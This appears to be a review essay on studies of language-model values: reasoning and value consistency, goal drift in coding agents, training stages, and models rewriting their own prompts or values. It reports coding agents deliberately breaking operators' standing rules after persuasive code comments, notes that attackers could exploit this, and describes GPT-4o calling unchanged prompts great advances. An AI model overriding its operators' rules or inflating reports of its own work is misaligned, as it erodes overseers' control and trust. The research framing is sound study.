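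The table shows how well the replies matched the models' own ratings in 500 scenarios. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | −0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | −0.045 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | −0.043 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | +0.021 |

Reasoning made three of the four models follow their stated values slightly less closely, and the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power or excitement in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. It kept security more often. For example, it might note that a user would find starting a business thrilling, then advise her only to protect her savings.

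Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but does not bring the model's actions into line with its values. But the models rated the values in a separate task, without the four steps, so the reasoning may have changed which values they favoured for a good reason. For example, a model might rate ambition as something it would encourage, then reason that the user is exhausted and advise her to rest. Asking the model to rate the values again after reasoning would help to distinguish such a change from pseudo-deliberation. The scoring also treats a reply that never mentions a value as neutral about it, so a shorter or more focused reply can look like a departure from the model's values.

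Either way, the study doesn't support the view that more thought corrects values, because it didn't test whether the advice got better. It does show that a model's stated values predict what it will do even less reliably after it reasons, much as ethicists' judgments about eating meat poorly predicted whether they ate it.

In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found that reasoning can also make models less cooperative. One of their tests was a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. In a typical version, each of four players has 100 points, and the organiser doubles whatever is in the pot and divides it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, but the other three gain 50 each. GPT-4o cooperated less when prompted to reason step by step, and models built to reason generally cooperated less than models that were not.

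This is modest evidence against the hope that better reasoning makes agents kinder. It fits Byrnes's view that agents can get better at calculating their interests without caring more about anyone else. But it doesn't show that reasoning made the models care less about others, because a model might treat any game with points as a request to score highly, and reasoning may only have helped it do so.

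### Long tasks and conflicting instructions

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models keep following an instruction that conflicts with values they learned in training. It tested coding agents, which are models that edit a software project with little supervision. Each agent received twelve requests in random order and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One such rule required the agent to export users' records without anonymising them, on the grounds that the full data was more useful, while the opposite rule required it to anonymise everything.

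Some runs included code comments with arguments against the rule. The mildest were written like tips from a colleague, and the strongest like notices from lawyers or regulators. The researchers compared usefulness with privacy, and both convenience and efficiency with security, and ran each condition ten times.

GPT-5 mini followed the rule to export raw records when no comments opposed it, but broke the rule almost every time when the comments argued for privacy. In another experiment, the rule favoured efficiency and the comments argued for security. A second model checked for deliberate violations and found none at GPT-5 mini's first request, but found them in every run by the ninth. When the rule favoured privacy or security and the comments argued against it, GPT-5 mini mostly followed the rule.

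Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry when privacy conflicted with usefulness and when security conflicted with convenience, but it rarely broke the efficiency rule. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, drifting away from privacy when the comments argued for usefulness and telling the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

Some violations were probably mistakes. GPT-5 mini and Grok were told to put passwords directly into the code for convenience, but they increasingly failed to do so even without any comments against it. The second model found no sign that they had planned this, so they may have lost track of the instruction.

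Even the deliberate violations don't necessarily show that a model's values changed. A new employee who was told to export raw data and then found a legal department notice forbidding it might reasonably conclude that the company had changed its policy. The asymmetry could also come partly from the arguments, because avoiding a large fine is a better reason to break a rule than avoiding a delay of a fraction of a second. A fairer test would use comments that people had rated equally persuasive in both directions.

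The results give weak support to the view that good values can last, since GPT-5 mini and Haiku tended to return to values that developers probably wanted them to have. They give less support to goal preservation, because these agents may only have responded to familiar arguments, without foreseeing the consequences of changing their goals. Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit the same tendency by inventing a security concern. A developer who checked only the first request would have missed much of the drift, even though the model was no more capable by the ninth.

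A mismatch that looks like drift may also have been there from the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had models play about 1,200 people with different backgrounds and values and discuss topics such as retirement ages. More than half of these characters failed to express their assigned values from the outset, while only 2–7% drifted over later conversations. A researcher who looked only at the final conversations could easily have blamed the discussions for most of the mismatch. The models were playing assigned roles, so the steadiness of those roles is weak evidence about the models' own values.

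### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Developers usually turn a text predictor into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, developers train it towards the better of two answers to the same question. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama and Qwen models through both stages. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify its answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

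Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, and it came early. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. When they trained the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, neutral answers hardly changed and supportive ones rose by 15 points. These results match the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. The people who made these datasets mainly wanted models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions on immigration.

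Bhatia and colleagues report that preference optimisation with two popular datasets then changed models' positions little. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so training on them does little to shift a model's position. But one method raised support on questions about climate change by 27 points, which is more than training on Alpaca had changed answers about immigration.

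To find out what preference optimisation could do with clearer examples, the researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides. The results depended on the method:

- Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the pairs themselves, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the model already leaned that way. When the researchers rewarded opposition instead, it moved the model only part of the way.
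- Proximal policy optimisation penalises the model for moving far from where it started, and changed its answers hardly at all.
- A simpler method called SimPO raised support by 15 points.

The first of these results looks like an amplified preference, but the training strengthened it without any sign that the model had become more capable. The result also shows that the order of training can matter, since models that already lean in opposite directions can end up with different preferences even if both then learn from the same pairs.

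This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can instil values nobody intended. But the positions were fairly predictable from the examples, which is encouraging for developers who hope to choose a model's values. The results don't support the idea that models correct their values as they learn, since the answers moved in whichever direction the examples leaned. The results also cover only positions on public questions. A model might support immigration because it cares about migrants, because it believes immigration helps the economy, or because its training examples were agreeable about everything, and only the first would involve a terminal value.

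Other experiments have found that models may sometimes act to preserve their existing values during training, which is closer to what Omohundro predicted.

### Letting a model rewrite its own instructions

In the experiments so far, someone other than the model chose what would change. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let models rewrite their own system prompts. A system prompt is text that a model reads before a conversation begins, such as a description of the kind of assistant it should be. Each run began with an empty prompt and repeated the same steps:

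1. The model read its current prompt and drafted a new one.
2. It tested the draft by talking to a copy of itself that used it.
3. It adopted the draft, rejected it, or declared that no further change was worthwhile.
4. If it adopted the draft, it left a note for the next version of itself, which started again from the first step.

Stroganov tested six models with three sets of instructions. In "freedom" mode, the model could do whatever it liked, including nothing. In "happiness" mode, it had to make itself happier, and in "improvement" mode, it had to make itself better by its own definition. Each model had three runs in each mode, for a total of 54. Most runs could last up to 20 versions, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

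Only the system prompt changed, not the weights, so this was a much smaller self-modification than the kind Omohundro and Everitt describe. A model can leave honesty out of its new prompt and still be honest, and a model with the same weights writes the next prompt.

### When the models stopped

Whether a model declared itself finished depended more on which model it was than on its instructions.

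| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Share of drafts it rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 2.8 |

For some models, whether they finished still depended on the instructions. Grok-4 always finished in freedom and happiness modes but never in improvement mode, where it kept adding causes such as sustainability and health literacy to its values. GPT-5.1 always finished in freedom mode and never in happiness mode. With only three runs in each condition, one different result would change a model's finishing rate by 33 percentage points.

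The Claude models examined themselves and found nothing left to change, but they may have stopped for reasons other than reaching reflective equilibrium. Claude Opus said that it could find no clear failures to fix, which is a judgment about its performance and not necessarily about its values. Stroganov had also told the models that stopping was acceptable, and Anthropic may have trained its models to be more cautious about unnecessary changes. A better test would restart a finished model with its final prompt, give it new arguments against what the prompt says, and see whether it still made no changes.

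In one happiness run, Gemini failed to settle on an identity. It named itself the Weaver, then decided that a tapestry was dead and became the Gardener. It found the Gardener's responsibilities a burden and became the Resonator, then later gave that up as too heavy and became the Prism. It returned to the same few characters every four or five versions. This only loosely resembles the stamp collector's circular swaps, because Gemini may just have taken the request to become happier to mean that it had to find something wrong with its current self.

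### Whether the changes were improvements

Stroganov also checked whether the changes made in improvement mode affected the models' answers. For a sample of changes, each model answered one of its own test questions once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each. If its choice depended on the order of the answers, Stroganov counted them as indistinguishable.

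| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably tell any of its sampled changes apart, although it described them in its notes as great advances. In its fiftieth version, for example, it kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse by its own judgment, partly because its prompts became so long. This is a mild, practical version of the problem of small mistakes that Tětek and colleagues described.

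The Claude models did better, but mostly on their first change, from an empty prompt to one they had written. Of their six later changes, two improved the results, two worsened them and two made no distinguishable difference. None of the models took into account that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance. These results are evidence against assuming that a system that tries to improve itself will succeed. They are weaker evidence about values, because most of the test questions were ordinary requests for help.

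### What the models said they valued

Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared as a value in at least five of every model's nine runs. They were already in the first version, so the models did not discover them by reflecting. Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts that the models wrote in freedom mode for a set of words related to domination, deception or seeking power, and found none of them.

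The core was less stable than this may suggest. Stroganov classified the values by meaning only in the first and last versions, and tracked them by keyword in between. At some point, 22 of the 54 runs dropped keywords for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty, though the words sometimes came back. GPT-4o kept most of the shared vocabulary for 101 versions while replacing about 30% of each prompt's distinct words at every step.

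This persistence is only weak evidence of goal preservation. The same weights wrote every version, so there was little to change the values behind later versions. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite anything, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, which suggests that the values came from the models' original training. Because the weights stayed the same, none of the models became much more capable, so the results also give only slight support to the view that good values can survive growth. A prompt can also keep mentioning honesty after the model has begun to lie, and Stroganov did not test for that.

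The repeated runs are a rough test of Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that small early accidents can determine what an agent ends up valuing. Runs with the same model and instructions began from the same state and differed only through chance. To compare their results, Stroganov divided the number of values that two final prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, two prompts that each list four values and share three score 3/5, or 0.6. Prompts from the same model scored 0.59 on average, and prompts from different models scored 0.48.

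Chance had a large effect on which values a model wrote down, but the runs did not differ completely. In happiness mode, one copy of Grok-4 called itself "Grok, an AI by xAI" throughout, while another renamed itself "Lumen" in its first version. The results slightly support Yudkowsky and Soares on how unpredictably an agent describes itself, but it is hard to say whether these copies would have behaved differently in any way that mattered.

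One run closely resembled Ngo's value systematization. Asked to make itself happier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It explained that values produce behaviour and that instructions for carrying them out are unnecessary. But it could drop the instructions because it had already learned how to behave in training. Other models lengthened their prompts. Given the same request, GPT-5.1 once expanded its prompt to more than 2,800 words, mostly by giving itself permission to feel glad. These runs don't show that intelligent systems generally tend to simplify their values.

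### Coding agents that revise their own values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested self-written values on a more practical task. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. At the start of every session, it read a short statement based on one of Schwartz's four groups of values. The openness statement told it to prefer bold changes to safe ones, and the conservation statement told it to reuse what had already worked. One control group received irrelevant text, and another received a sentence saying that the agent had no values.

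These statements affected what the agents built. On a programming-contest problem about drawing the best polygon, all ten agents with the openness statement scored higher than all ten with the conservation statement. The openness agents searched freely among possible shapes, while the conservation agents kept to simpler shapes made from columns.

Liang and colleagues then let agents edit their own values as they worked on this one problem. The table gives the average final scores in thousands.

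| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent could edit its values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 572 | 557 |
| Conservation | 512 | 537 |
| Self-enhancement | 547 | 541 |
| Self-transcendence | 559 | 548 |
| Irrelevant text | 550 | 542 |
| No values | 550 | 552 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,000 points to 20,000. The agents that began with openness did worse than before (p = 0.009), and those that began with conservation did better (p = 0.045). The second result is less secure than it looks, because if editing made no difference to any of the six groups and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 24% chance of at least one p-value that low.

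Similar scores don't mean that the agents ended up with similar values, just as two chess players can win equally often, one by attacking and the other by defending. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that most of the revised statements had become specific to the problem and that they tended to grow to several times their original length. For example, an agent might have begun with a general preference for bold changes and ended with detailed advice about polygons.

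That is evidence against a general tendency towards simpler and broader values, and is closer to what Ngo calls value concretization. The results also give little support to the idea that agents improve their values when they can, since the agents with the most successful statement did worse after editing it. The agents also did not protect the values they were given, although a simple reading of goal preservation might predict that they would. But they may never have held these values for their own sake. If an agent wanted a high score and treated boldness as advice on how to get one, Bostrom would expect it to revise that advice as it learned more about the problem.

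Liang and colleagues did not test whether the revised values carried over to other tasks. Giving the agents a second problem of a different kind would help show whether they had come to value boldness for its own sake or were only using it to solve the first problem. An agent that valued boldness for its own sake might stay bold even when caution scored better, while one that had only been using it would have no reason to keep it if it did not help.
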